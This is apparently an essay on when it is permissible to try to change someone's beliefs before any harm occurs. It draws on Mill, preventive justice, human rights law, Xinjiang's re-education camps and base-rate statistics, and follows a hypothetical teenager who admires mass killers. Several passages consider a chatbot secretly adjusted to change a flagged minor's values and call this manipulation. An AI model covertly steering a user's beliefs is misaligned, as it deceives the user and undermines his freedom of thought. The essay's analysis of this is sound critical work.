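# Risk thresholds for intervening on beliefs before any harm occurs

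## What a risk threshold for influencing beliefs is

A risk threshold for influencing beliefs is the level of predicted harm at which it becomes permissible to try to change the beliefs or values of someone who has not yet harmed anyone. Governments set such thresholds when they run programmes against radicalisation, such as Prevent in Britain. Doctors, teachers and AI companies apply them too, often without writing them down. Preemptive influence is an attempt to change someone's beliefs or values because others predict that person will cause harm. A measure is any step taken to do this, from a voluntary conversation to compulsory re-education.

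In a hypothetical case, a 17-year-old tells a teacher, and later a chatbot, that he admires mass killers. He has no plan, target or weapon. The teacher could argue with him over lunch, ask a counsellor to see him or ring the police. The company behind the chatbot could train it to challenge his views, close his account or pass his messages on. The school could order him onto a course meant to change his mind. What may any of them do to change his views, and what must they first predict about him?

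It seems plain that the teacher may argue with him even if the predicted risk of harm is almost zero, and that forcing him through re-education requires a much higher risk. Each measure therefore has its own threshold, which rises with the burden the measure places on him, including lost privacy, stigma and interference with his thinking.

### Probability, severity and nearness

Probability is how likely the 17-year-old is to cause the harm if nobody steps in. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Nearness is how soon it would happen. Each can change independently of the other two.

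Probability differs between a boy who admires killers and one who has also drawn up a list of classmates and bought a rifle. The fear in both cases is of the same shooting in the same term, but the boy with the rifle is far more likely to carry it out. Severity differs between two boys who are equally likely to turn violent next week if one would punch somebody and the other would fire into a full canteen. Nearness differs between two boys who are equally likely to kill, one on Friday and the other in a year. The extra time matters in practice because a teacher can have many conversations in a year and perhaps one before Friday.

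Nearness and probability are separate, since a distant harm can be almost certain and an immediate one unlikely. People confuse these two more than any other pair, partly because of the word "imminent", the strictest legal form of nearness. A probability also means little without a time period. The chance that the boy kills someone this month differs from the chance that he ever does, and an official who quotes one while thinking of the other will set the threshold in the wrong place.

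OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has used a rule that covers probability, nearness and severity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the company would report a user to the police only for a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". "Credible" refers to the harm's probability, "imminent" to its nearness, and "serious physical harm" to its severity. The rule gives no figures for these, so two careful people can read the same messages and disagree about whether they meet the rule. Figures for probability and severity would make it possible to look for the break-even point, where the expected benefit of a measure equals its burden.

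### What Mill's harm principle leaves open

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the best-known account of when society may interfere with a person. Mill's harm principle holds that the only rightful purpose of exercising power over an adult against his will is "to prevent harm to others". If someone admires mass killers, the principle allows compulsion only to protect the people he might kill, not because his tastes are vile or because he would be happier without them. It does not specify how likely the killing must be to justify compulsion.

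Mill came close to that question several times. He wrote that a "definite risk of damage" to a person or to the public takes conduct out of the province of liberty. He thought society should put up with "merely contingent" injury, meaning harm from conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts nobody in particular. He never said how large a risk must be to count as definite. He also denied that probability of damage is enough by itself to justify interference. For example, a candidate who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but Mill thought society was right to allow it.

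Mill's examples of permissible prevention are more useful than his formulas. Mill would let anyone stop a person who is "evidently preparing to commit a crime", and would let a court forbid a man to get drunk if it had already convicted him of violence while drunk. In both cases, the evidence is something the person has done. Mill wanted such evidence because he thought officials were more likely to abuse prevention than punishment. He observed that they could fairly describe almost any lawful freedom as making some crime easier. The worry applies at least as strongly to beliefs, since an official could connect many political and religious convictions with somebody's violence.

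Two limits on Mill's principle affect the 17-year-old. First, it restricts compulsion, in which Mill included the pressure of public opinion, but not persuasion. Mill accepted reasoning with a man or entreating him, even for the man's own good, so on his view the compulsory course needs a threshold but the teacher's argument over lunch does not. Second, the principle excludes anyone below the legal age of adulthood, which in most countries means it won't cover the boy until he turns 18, within a year. It would be strange if his birthday settled the matter. Mill exempted the young because they need care and education, which is a good reason to talk to the boy but a poor reason to open a police file that follows him into adult life.

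Mill held that people should have complete liberty of opinion and feeling, much as human rights law now gives absolute protection to the freedom to hold a thought. This creates a difficulty for anyone setting a threshold, because Mill allows interference to prevent harm to other people, but not interference with the beliefs that are predicted to lead to it.

### Influencing, restricting and punishing

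An adult can influence the 17-year-old by trying to change what he believes or values without changing his options, or restrict him by taking options away, for instance by locking up the family's guns or searching his bag at the school gate. Restriction can work perfectly even if he still admires killers. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* (2019), discuss a pure form of restriction, which they call technological management. For example, concrete barriers on a bridge stop a driver from mounting the pavement without giving him any moral or prudential reason to want to stay off it.

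Punishment is a penalty the state imposes for an offence that someone has already committed, and for Beyleveld and Brownsword its purpose is to denounce the wrong. The boy has not committed an offence. Actual measures often blur these distinctions. A school that orders him onto a course restricts his time to influence his beliefs, and if his classmates find out, he may well experience it as a punishment.

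Beliefs are harder to target than conduct or intentions. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff separates fantasising and contemplating, which a person can complete in thought, from deciding and intending, which remain unfulfilled unless the person acts. Gabriel Mendlow's *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018) builds on this distinction. Someone who intends to kill has committed himself to watching for an opportunity, taking it when he can, and avoiding whatever would make the killing impossible. Someone who only wants an enemy dead, or believes there is some reason to kill him, has made no such commitment. Mendlow thinks such wishes and beliefs are fairly common and not a sure sign of violence. Jordan Wallace-Wolf's *Think Again*, an article on why the law does not punish thoughts, also separates beliefs from intentions, on the ground that beliefs do not aim at action.

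The 17-year-old would therefore have to go from admiring killers to wanting to copy them, then decide to do it, find a weapon and use it. That path includes a free choice he has not made. This makes any prediction about him weaker, because nobody can infer the choice from his beliefs. It also gives him a moral claim to make the choice himself. Duff argues that the law should leave even a person with a criminal intention the chance to abandon it. Others may warn the teenager and reason with him, since that treats him as someone who can respond to reasons, but they should be slow to coerce him.

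Mendlow finds this too generous. He replies that when the evidence is unambiguous, giving a would-be killer the benefit of the doubt looks naive, and that stopping him may even show him more respect, because it takes his decision seriously. This reply is strong when a man has bought the gun and named the day, but it has very little force in the boy's case, because he has formed no intention that anyone could be sure about.

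There is still a case for starting with beliefs, because a conversation at 17 is gentler than an armed arrest at 18 and may come early enough to make a difference. Mendlow concedes that authoritarian governments, which zealously criminalise heterodox beliefs, have a not altogether implausible view of how dangerous those beliefs are. But only weak evidence is available at that stage, so the case for starting early supports only measures that weak evidence could justify.

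Criminologists use the term "pre-crime" for action that anticipates an offence. Philip K. Dick coined it in his 1956 story "The Minority Report", in which three mutants foresee murders and the police detain the future murderers. In *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007), Lucia Zedner applied the term to a society that has come to treat crime chiefly as a risk to prevent rather than a wrong to respond to afterwards. She later criticised the term in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, written for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, arguing that it labels as criminal something that has not happened and that punishing people on that basis denies them the chance to remain innocent. Even in Dick's story the future is not fixed, since the minority report of the title describes a different one.

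Zedner's examples from British law show how early the state already acts. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends an act of terrorism commits an offence by doing anything to prepare for it. Buying a map or a railway timetable with that intention is enough, and the maximum sentence is life. But the person must still form an intention and act on it, and the 17-year-old has done neither. Anyone who tries to change his beliefs because of what he might do is therefore intervening before the point at which one of the most far-reaching offences on her list would apply.

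### Three places to look for an answer

Preventive justice is the use of state power against people for what they may do, and the theory of its limits. In his *Review of Preventive Justice* (2015), Henrique Carvalho summarizes the problem that Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner set out in their book *Preventive Justice*: the state owes everyone protection from harm and also owes justice to the individual it suspects, but in practice it usually puts protection first. Carvalho objects that they take their limits from the theory of punishment and spend too little time on why prevention seems legitimate.

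Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Philosophers ask when the exposure is itself a wrong. Mendlow argues that a competent person with the means to kill knowingly creates a risk of death just by forming the intention to kill, and that it seems to make no moral difference that the risk begins in the person's mind. The authorities impose risk too, because they expose a harmless boy to the chance of treatment he has done nothing to deserve.

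Precautionary reasoning is for cases in which nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a grave harm. Someone who reasons this way acts against the harm without waiting for proof that it will occur. Beyleveld and Brownsword apply the same caution to the state's restrictions and demand safeguards for people it might restrict by mistake.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a person flagged as dangerous who would not have harmed anyone. A false negative is a person who is not flagged but does cause harm. With the same evidence, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both.

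False positives are especially hard to identify in prevention. If a court convicts the wrong man, there is a fact about who committed the crime, and new evidence may reveal it. But if a counsellor talks to the 17-year-old for six months and he never hurts anyone, it is unclear whether the counsellor saved lives or the boy was never going to do anything. Beyleveld and Brownsword consider the objection that the term "false positive" has no meaning in prevention because there is nothing to check against. They answer that courts also rely in practice on evidence and reasonable belief, without direct access to what happened, so the term can be used in both settings. They also think the wrong is comparable to that of a wrongful conviction, because a state that singles someone out for a preventive restriction has made an adverse moral judgment about him and set aside the presumption that he will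 respect other people.

They conclude that the state should restrict a person only when the evidence shows beyond all reasonable doubt that he would otherwise commit a crime, and they admit that predictive algorithms might not meet that standard. No restriction on the 17-year-old could meet it either. The standard has much in its favor for restrictions, but applying it to conversations would be absurd, because the teacher couldn't raise the subject until a massacre was almost certain.

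False negatives can make the news. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers read it. The Decoder reported that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The company closed the account but did not report the user to the police. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the police alleged about eight months later that the user, then 18, had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

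OpenAI had seen enough to meet its threshold for banning her, but not its threshold for reporting her. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means or timing in a chat. She said the company would report the same account under the new criteria.

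Such a change makes it unclear which side of the threshold a teenager falls on if he admires mass killers but mentions no target, means or timing. Tumbler Ridge is a strong reason to take him seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous he is, because users who wrote similar things and then hurt nobody don't make the news.

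## How far different measures intrude on a person's thinking

Whether the evidence about the 17-year-old is strong enough depends on the proposed measure. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI considered the same messages enough to close an account but not to call the police. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to choose the measure first and work out its burden on the person.

The burden of a measure includes how much it interferes with a person's thinking, as well as the time and discomfort it involves. A two-hour school assembly takes up more of a boy's day than a five-minute message from a stranger who pretends to share his tastes. But the message interferes more with his thinking, because he doesn't know that anyone is trying to change it.

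### A ladder from public information to re-education

Governments and companies already use many of these measures, and Henschke and Reed (2021) describe several in *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online*. The mildest is education for everyone, such as teaching pupils to check where a story came from. An open offer to talk is more personal. Facebook and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that works on extremism, ran pilot projects in Britain, France and Germany that looked for people with extremist views online and offered them a conversation. The organisers hoped some would then agree to see a mental health worker or a trained mentor.

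Other measures depend on concealment. Former extremists and religious scholars join online forums under pseudonyms, get to know members and draw them into discussing their views. Governments also pay community groups to publish messages against extremism. Henschke and Reed note that a group that discloses the money may lose its audience's trust, and a group that hides it may lose much more if the truth comes out. The "redirect method", which Google's offshoot Jigsaw piloted, is a milder case. It shows people who search for violent extremist content advertisements that lead to videos rebutting the recruiters. Viewers can see that these are advertisements but may not realise why they got them. A chatbot that its maker had secretly trained to steer certain users away from violence would be closer to the pseudonymous outreach in forums.

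Authorities can also make attending support sessions a condition of keeping a school place, a job or a chance of parole. Compulsory re-education is the most intrusive measure, because the person has to take part and the authorities decide when his views have improved enough. Deleting extremist videos falls outside this ranking, since it restricts what people can watch without trying to persuade them of anything.

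The table scores each measure on five features. Disclosure means the person knows who is trying to influence him and why. Consent and the ability to refuse are separate, because a man may sign a form only to keep his job, and a passer-by can ignore a poster he never agreed to see. Reversibility covers whether the person can get back what he lost and whether he can later reconsider what he came to believe.

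| Measure | Disclosure | Consent | Targeting | Ability to refuse | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | High if it names its sponsor | Seldom sought | Everyone | High, though lower in a classroom | High |
| Offered conversation | High if the reason is clear | Yes | One person | High if refusal has no penalty | High, apart from any record |
| Undisclosed targeted persuasion | Low or none | None | One person or a small group | Very low | Uncertain, as he can't re-examine an influence he never noticed |
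| Help as a condition of a benefit | Usually high | Under pressure | One person | Only by giving up the benefit | Depends on the benefit and the record |
| Compulsory re-education | Often poor on reasons and length | None | One person or a whole group | None | Low |

These scores describe typical cases, and the details can change them. A counsellor's offer is hardly voluntary if the school records a refusal as a warning sign. The order of the middle measures is also open to dispute. Taking away someone's free gym pass for skipping a mentoring session interferes less than having an undercover police officer befriend him, but making his schooling or medical treatment depend on attending the session interferes more.

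### What human rights law puts beyond any threshold

On one view, no risk is great enough to justify the most intrusive measures. International law largely supports this view. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and lawyers distinguish between holding a belief and manifesting it. A state may limit manifestations, such as public ceremonies, where this is necessary to protect public safety or other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, stated in its *General comment No. 22* (1993) that no limits are permissible on thought or on having a belief, even in a public emergency. Non-religious beliefs receive the same protection.

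Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights follows the same pattern, allowing limits only on manifesting a religion or belief. Its protection is weaker on paper in an emergency, because the Convention does not list it among the rights that a state must respect even then.

The Committee also wrote that nobody may compel a person to reveal his thoughts. A school that forces the 17-year-old to explain what he believes may therefore break this rule before it tries to change his beliefs. Its *General comment No. 34* (2011), on freedom of opinion, extends protection to "actual, perceived or supposed" opinions, so a government that punishes a man for a belief he never held also violates his rights.

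An absolute right differs from a very high threshold because no level of risk overrides it. Suppose a government knew that the boy would kill unless it forced him to stop admiring killers. Under the Covenant, it still could not force him, though it could take away his gun and arrest him when he broke the law. This rule is less reckless than it sounds, because officials who were close to certain would probably have evidence of preparation and could act on that without interfering with his opinions.

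Shortland, Evans and Colautti (2021), in *A Public Health Ethics Model of Countering Violent Extremism*, compare violent extremism to an infectious disease and draw on arguments for vaccination schedules that a state may enforce. They hold that a measure is justified to the degree that it is necessary, effective, proportionate, accountable to the public and minimally infringing on individual rights. Nearly all of these criteria are matters of degree, so a terrible enough harm could in principle justify a very intrusive measure. The comparison also fails because a vaccine protects a child whatever the child thinks of it, while a measure against a belief works only by changing what the person thinks.

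### Mendlow on force and the mind

Gabriel Mendlow's *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* offers a reason for the absolute rule that does not depend on thoughts being harmless. Under what Mendlow calls the Enforceability Constraint, the state may punish a type of wrong only if it may also use direct force to stop it. For example, police who may arrest a man for assault may also drag him off his victim. Mendlow combines this constraint with a right of mental integrity, meaning a right to be free from direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. If both principles hold, the state may not punish a thought, because it may not force that thought out of someone's head.

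Perjury looks like a counterexample to Mendlow's argument, because courts punish it, yet no court official may drug a witness into honesty. Mendlow could answer that the official may still stop the lie without interfering with the witness's mind, by ordering the witness off the stand. I think this answer works only if stopping the speech counts as stopping the wrong, as it plainly does for perjury.

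A compulsory course is a harder case for Mendlow's argument than a forced injection. A lecture in a locked room confines the listener's body, but he can still judge what he hears. The coercion extends to his beliefs once his release depends on what he says he believes.

International bodies have seldom had to apply the right to freedom of thought. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first full attempt within the UN to describe what the right covers. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, found only one possible case in which the UN Human Rights Committee had considered freedom of thought as such. In that case, decided in 2003, South Korea had offered a prisoner, Yong-Joo Kang, better treatment and a better chance of parole if he renounced his political opinions. The Committee called the system coercive, although it worked partly through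 inducements, and found a violation. It also remarked that South Korea had not shown the system to be necessary, which was an odd point to raise because the right allows no exceptions.

### Whether an absolute right forbids persuasion

Three arguments support reading the right to freedom of thought narrowly, so that it does not forbid every attempt to change a belief. Shaheed reports that the people who wrote the Covenant reasoned that coercion should not include "moral or intellectual persuasion". A right without exceptions also has to be fairly narrow, or teachers, parents, preachers and advertisers would break it every day. And persuasion fits the idea behind the right. *A Commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* quotes the jurist Manfred Nowak, who traced freedom of thought to the assumption that a person is a rational being and master of his own destiny.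 Someone who offers the boy reasons and listens to his answers treats him that way.

The case for a broader reading is that a government can influence the boy in ways most people can't. Without threatening him, it can choose him because of what it suspects he thinks, study him, and approach him through people whose jobs and motives he can't see. Shaheed notes that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and several national constitutions protect mental integrity, and that some scholars read this as a right against "significant, non-consensual interference with one's mind". That is wider than Mendlow's version, which requires direct force. A comparison with the body makes the wider version attractive. A doctor who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation is painless and does him good, and it would be strange if the mind had less protection. On this reading,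 a secret campaign to change the boy's values could be wrong however much danger he posed.

The word "significant" is hard to apply. If a sad film or a clever advertisement counts as significant interference, the right covers almost everything. If neither counts, somebody has to decide how much interference is too much. Shaheed found that the relevant courts had not yet clarified whether mental integrity includes protection from manipulation.

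Shaheed divides possible violations of the right to freedom of thought into coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification changes brain chemistry or function directly without free and informed consent, as forced medication might. Manipulation works through a person's psychology but takes control of it. To identify manipulation, he suggests looking at consent, concealment, imbalance of power and harm, although some of the people he consulted thought harm was not essential. An influence that undermines rational decision-making may violate the right even when its aim is good.

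The narrower reading is better, provided it covers manipulation as well as coercion. It lets people argue openly, which is hard to explain under the broader reading, and it still protects the boy from the false friend. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person were open about it. If the teacher said, "I'm worried about you and I want to change your mind," the conversation could carry on. If the friend in the forum admitted who had sent him, the friendship would probably end, because it relied on the boy's ignorance. The test won't settle every case, because a community group that hides its funding may still be giving sound arguments, which readers can check for themselves.

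His age strengthens the objection to concealment. According to Shaheed, the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, including through automated systems. The Covenant binds states, not companies, so a chatbot's maker can't breach it as a ministry can. But states also have a duty to protect people's rights from private interference.

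### Xinjiang

Officials in Xinjiang, in north-western China, set a very low threshold for compulsory re-education. The harm they said they were preventing was serious. The Chinese government attributed thousands of attacks between 1990 and 2016 to separatists, terrorists and extremists, and in 2014 it launched the "Strike Hard" campaign against them.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022) examined how officials identified people at risk of extremism. In December 2014, local authorities reportedly began handing out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism. The list included inciting jihad, but also growing a big beard as a young or middle-aged man, suddenly giving up drink and cigarettes, and resisting football and singing competitions. A 2017 regional regulation listed 15 "primary expressions" of extremism, including refusing radio and television. OHCHR concluded that the indicators did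 not appear to be based on evidence linking them to terrorism or violent extremism, and many were ways of being a Muslim or disagreeing with the government.

Police also used a data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to identify people. Leaked bulletins from the regional Communist Party command give examples. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reported that screening had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reported at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three times or more.

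The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the results for four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and criminally detained 706. They listed another 5,508 as temporarily impossible to detain, which leaves 419 people unaccounted for. Of the 18,485 people officials acted against, about 85% went to education and training, roughly 22 for every person criminally detained.

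The bulletin also lists problems with the checks. Some flagged people had moved away, some had phones registered under other names, and some had died and other people were still using their documents. The command told officials that people who were difficult to check were "risks within risks", although such findings would normally lower confidence in the system. Under that rule, missing evidence counts against a person, and he has little chance of clearing himself.

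The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the leak in 2019, and the Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". The UN human rights office (OHCHR) assessed some leaked Xinjiang documents as highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and used none as the only basis for a finding. The "Karakax list", which it considered highly likely to be authentic, gives reasons for sending 311 people to the centres. The reasons include having too many children, wearing a veil, and applying for a passport without leaving the country.

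The government described the centres as schools that people could leave at any time. OHCHR interviewed 26 former detainees, and none of those who had been in the centres said they could leave or go home for a visit. They generally stayed between two and 18 months, and nobody told them on arrival how long they would stay. They described political teaching, self-criticism and compulsory patriotic songs. Almost all described injections, pills or both, and said the medicines made them drowsy. Two-thirds reported treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, in the centres or on the way there. A leaked operating manual, Inkyfada's *China Cables Telegram* (2019), required video surveillance of dormitories and classrooms without blind spots.

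Abuse linked to belief also occurs outside China. At the UN Human Rights Council's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Religion or Belief* (2025), Shaheed's successor, Nazila Ghanea, said her office had received countless allegations over 39 years linking freedom of belief with torture and ill-treatment.

OHCHR found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention from at least 2017 to 2019 and said it might amount to crimes against humanity. It could not confirm how many people the centres had held or whether they had closed in 2019, as the government said. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so OHCHR relied mainly on treaties China had ratified and on customary law.

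Officials in Xinjiang made two separate mistakes when they singled people out for poor reasons, such as having a beard, and then forced them to recant. Better indicators would have sent fewer harmless people to the centres, but forcing even a dangerous man to recant would still have violated his freedom of thought. A milder measure would have reduced the burden on each person without justifying how they were chosen.

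Low triggers are common in democracies too. Antonelli (2026), in *The Anderton Dilemma*, describes how teachers and youth workers in the Netherlands learn to look for withdrawal, sudden ideological rigidity and grievances expressed in absolutist terms. These signals can lead to mentoring, family counselling or psychological support before anyone has committed a crime. This is much easier to defend than Xinjiang's system because the usual measures are much lighter. Antonelli worries that such programmes still intervene in how young people form their political identities, and may stigmatise communities that feel singled out. Both effects are part of the burden, even when the help is kind.

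### Where the teenager's options fall

A media literacy lesson for the whole year group is public information. The 17-year-old may have to attend, but nobody has singled him out, and the Human Rights Committee accepts public school teaching about religions and ethics if it is neutral and objective. The teacher's argument over lunch is an offered conversation. So is a meeting with a counsellor, as long as he can say no without anyone recording the refusal in his file.

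How far the chatbot intrudes depends on how the company uses it. If the company tells users that the system will challenge praise for violence, and the boy can argue back or log off, talking to it resembles the conversation with the teacher. If the company marks his account as dangerous and secretly adjusts the chatbot to try to change his values, it is carrying out targeted persuasion on a minor, even if it means well. Telling him honestly what the chatbot is doing would remove much of the problem.

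Closing his account and calling the police both place a burden on him, but they fall outside the ladder because neither is an attempt to change his beliefs. The police might then take a step that does belong on the ladder, such as offering him a mentor.

The compulsory course needs the most care. If the school says he must attend or lose his place, it may violate Article 18, because the Committee named restricted access to education as a form of pressure that can do so. Whether it does depends largely on what the course demands. A state school can require him to learn how to handle anger or to stop threatening classmates, because those are demands about conduct, but it cannot make him renounce his opinions to return to class, whatever anyone predicts he will do.

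## Estimating how likely a belief is to lead to harm

Most of the measures still open to the school and the chatbot company depend on how likely the 17-year-old is to hurt someone, and nobody can tell that directly from his beliefs. Anyone estimating it has to start from the base rate, the share of a whole population that commits the harm in a stated period, and then adjust up or down for whatever else they know about him.

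### How often people with extreme beliefs turn violent

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. The figure is rough. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko compare this with perhaps hundreds of people who had taken part in jihadist action, which would be 1% of 50,000 if there were 500 of them and 0.4% if there were 200. The share of believers who acted was lower still, because some of those who took part did so for revenge, status or love, without jihadist ideas. But the share who ever act could be higher, because many of the people polled had decades left in which to do so.

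Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, also put the share who act below 1%. They cite McCauley and Moskalenko on this, so it is probably the same estimate and not a second measurement.

McCauley and Moskalenko explain the gap with two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who justify violence for it, up to those who feel personally obliged to be violent. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, up to terrorists who target civilians. Everyone has a place on both and can skip levels on either, so someone can spend his whole life near the top of the opinion pyramid and at the bottom of the action pyramid. The 17-year-old, who admires killers and has done nothing, is in roughly that position.

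Outside terrorism too, people often think about doing harm without acting on it. McCauley and Moskalenko cite surveys in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts, while 5% had ever attempted suicide. In another survey, as many as 91% of students reported homicidal thoughts, so a school that sent every student with such thoughts to a counsellor would have to send nearly all of them.

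Beliefs still give some information about risk. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour are strongly correlated, and that radical beliefs probably underlie almost all terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko would dispute the second claim, but on either view a belief can greatly increase someone's risk of committing an attack while the risk remains tiny. As an invented example, if half of a country's attackers came from the 5% of people who justify such attacks, someone in that 5% would be 19 times as likely to attack as someone outside it, but would still almost certainly never do so.

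### Which facts about a person raise the estimate

Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 127 studies from 20 countries to find which personal factors are linked to radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They examined 101 factors for attitudes, 45 for intentions and 33 for behaviour. They expressed each link as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most links were small or very small, but a few were moderate (0.30 to 0.49) or large (0.50 to 0.63).

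Social background had some of the weakest links, although researchers had studied it most. Psychological factors and factors that also predict ordinary crime had the strongest. Knowing that the boy is poor or that his parents are immigrants would therefore add little to a prediction, while knowing that he has a criminal record or violent friends would add more.

Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, took the 12 strongest correlates of radical intentions (willingness to use violence for a cause) from that review. The two strongest were identity fusion, in which a person's sense of self merges with a group (a correlation of 0.52), and obsessive passion, in which the cause comes to control the person (0.50). Radical attitudes came next at 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two things have in common,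 so radical attitudes account for about 23% of the variation in radical intentions. The list also includes anger (0.40), perceived discrimination (0.37), moral neutralization, meaning the ways people justify violence to themselves (0.36), and past activism (0.33).

These factors overlap, since someone who feels his group is mistreated is also likely to be angry. Bélanger and colleagues therefore tested all 12 together in a survey of 10,407 people in 40 countries. Moral neutralization, obsessive passion and perceived discrimination were still strongly linked to willingness after the analysis allowed for the other factors. Among 80 jihadist prisoners in Spain, the links with moral neutralization and obsessive passion held, but the link with perceived discrimination was weaker. These results suggest that the counsellor would probably learn more from asking whether the boy thinks the killers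 were right, and whether they have taken over his life, than from asking how many videos he has watched.

But the survey measured questionnaire answers, such as agreement with using violent means to help a cause, rather than violence itself. Even the prisoners reported their present willingness, so their answers can't show what would have predicted their crimes. Most of the studies that Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled also took all their measurements at one time, which makes it hard to tell whether a factor came before the radical views or after them.

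People with a history of activism expressed more willingness to use violence, but willingness and conduct can diverge widely. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) describes a comparison by Bartlett, Birdwell and King of 58 homegrown terrorists with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, been to university and had jobs. The samples are small, and the researchers compiled most of the terrorists' histories from court records and news reports. Still, an official who treats protesting as a warning sign could easily be flagging the safer group. McCauley and Moskalenko treat activism and radicalism as separate dimensions and recommend that governments promote non-violent activism.

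### Why an accurate test is mostly wrong about rare harms

All the figures in this example are invented. A country has 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 will carry out an attack in the next ten years. Officials give the whole population a test that flags 90% of future attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The test flags 9 of the 10 attackers. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless people, which is about 10,000. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged people who would cause the harm, is therefore 9 divided by about 10,009, which is about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100.

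The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the share of attackers the test catches *s*, and the share of harmless people it wrongly flags *f*:

positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Here, the chance that a flag is wrong is about 99.9%. People often miss this because a 1% error rate sounds like a 1% chance that any given flag is wrong.

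The flag raises the estimate of a person's risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100, a 90-fold increase. That might be enough to justify a friendly conversation, but the flagged person is still unlikely to attack.

A better test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless people, cutting these errors by nine-tenths, still flags about 1,000 of them along with the same 9 attackers. The positive predictive value rises to about 0.9%, so more than 99% of the people flagged are still harmless.

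A second signal can raise the positive predictive value much more if it is independent. This means that, among harmless people, those flagged by the first test are no more likely than the rest to be flagged by the second, and that the same holds among attackers. Suppose the second test is as accurate as the first, and officials apply it only to the 10,009 people already flagged. It flags about 8 of the 9 attackers and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless people, which raises the positive predictive value to about 7.5%. However, officials now miss nearly two attackers in ten instead of one.

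| Invented test for 1,000,000 people | Attackers flagged, out of 10 | Harmless people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% error rate | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| One test, 0.1% error rate | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent tests, each with a 1% error rate | 8.1 on average | About 100 | 7.5% |
| Two tests, where the second also flags half of the harmless people the first flagged | 8.1 on average | About 5,000 | 0.16% |

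The last row shows the result when the second signal mostly repeats the first. The 17-year-old told his teacher that he admires mass killers and later told a chatbot the same thing. If both report him, the second report gives the police very little extra evidence, because a dark sense of humour would explain both statements. A newly bought rifle and a list of classmates would be much closer to independent evidence, because they are not explained by dark humour.

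The same population also shows how much the correlations from the survey research could help identify attackers. Suppose officials had a questionnaire whose scores correlated at 0.5 with people's underlying tendency to attack, and both followed a bell curve. That correlation is about as strong as those of the best correlates of mere willingness. The 10,000 people with the highest scores would include between four and five of the 10 attackers, so about 0.05% of that group would attack.

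### Structured tools for assessing extremists

Professionals who assess suspected or convicted extremists usually work through a structured list of factors. The prison and probation service in England and Wales developed the Extremism Risk Guidance, or ERG22+, whose 22 factors cover a person's engagement with a cause, intent to do harm and capability to do it. The Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, VERA-2R, covers similar factors, including beliefs, intentions and personal history. The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, TRAP-18, lists eight warning behaviours that tend to occur shortly before an attack and ten longer-standing characteristics. All three guide an assessor's judgement without giving a probability.

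The boy has shown signs of one TRAP-18 warning behaviour, identifying with earlier attackers. Another is "leakage", which means telling a third party about an intention to do harm. His remarks count as leakage only if he has such an intention, and that is what the assessor is trying to find out.

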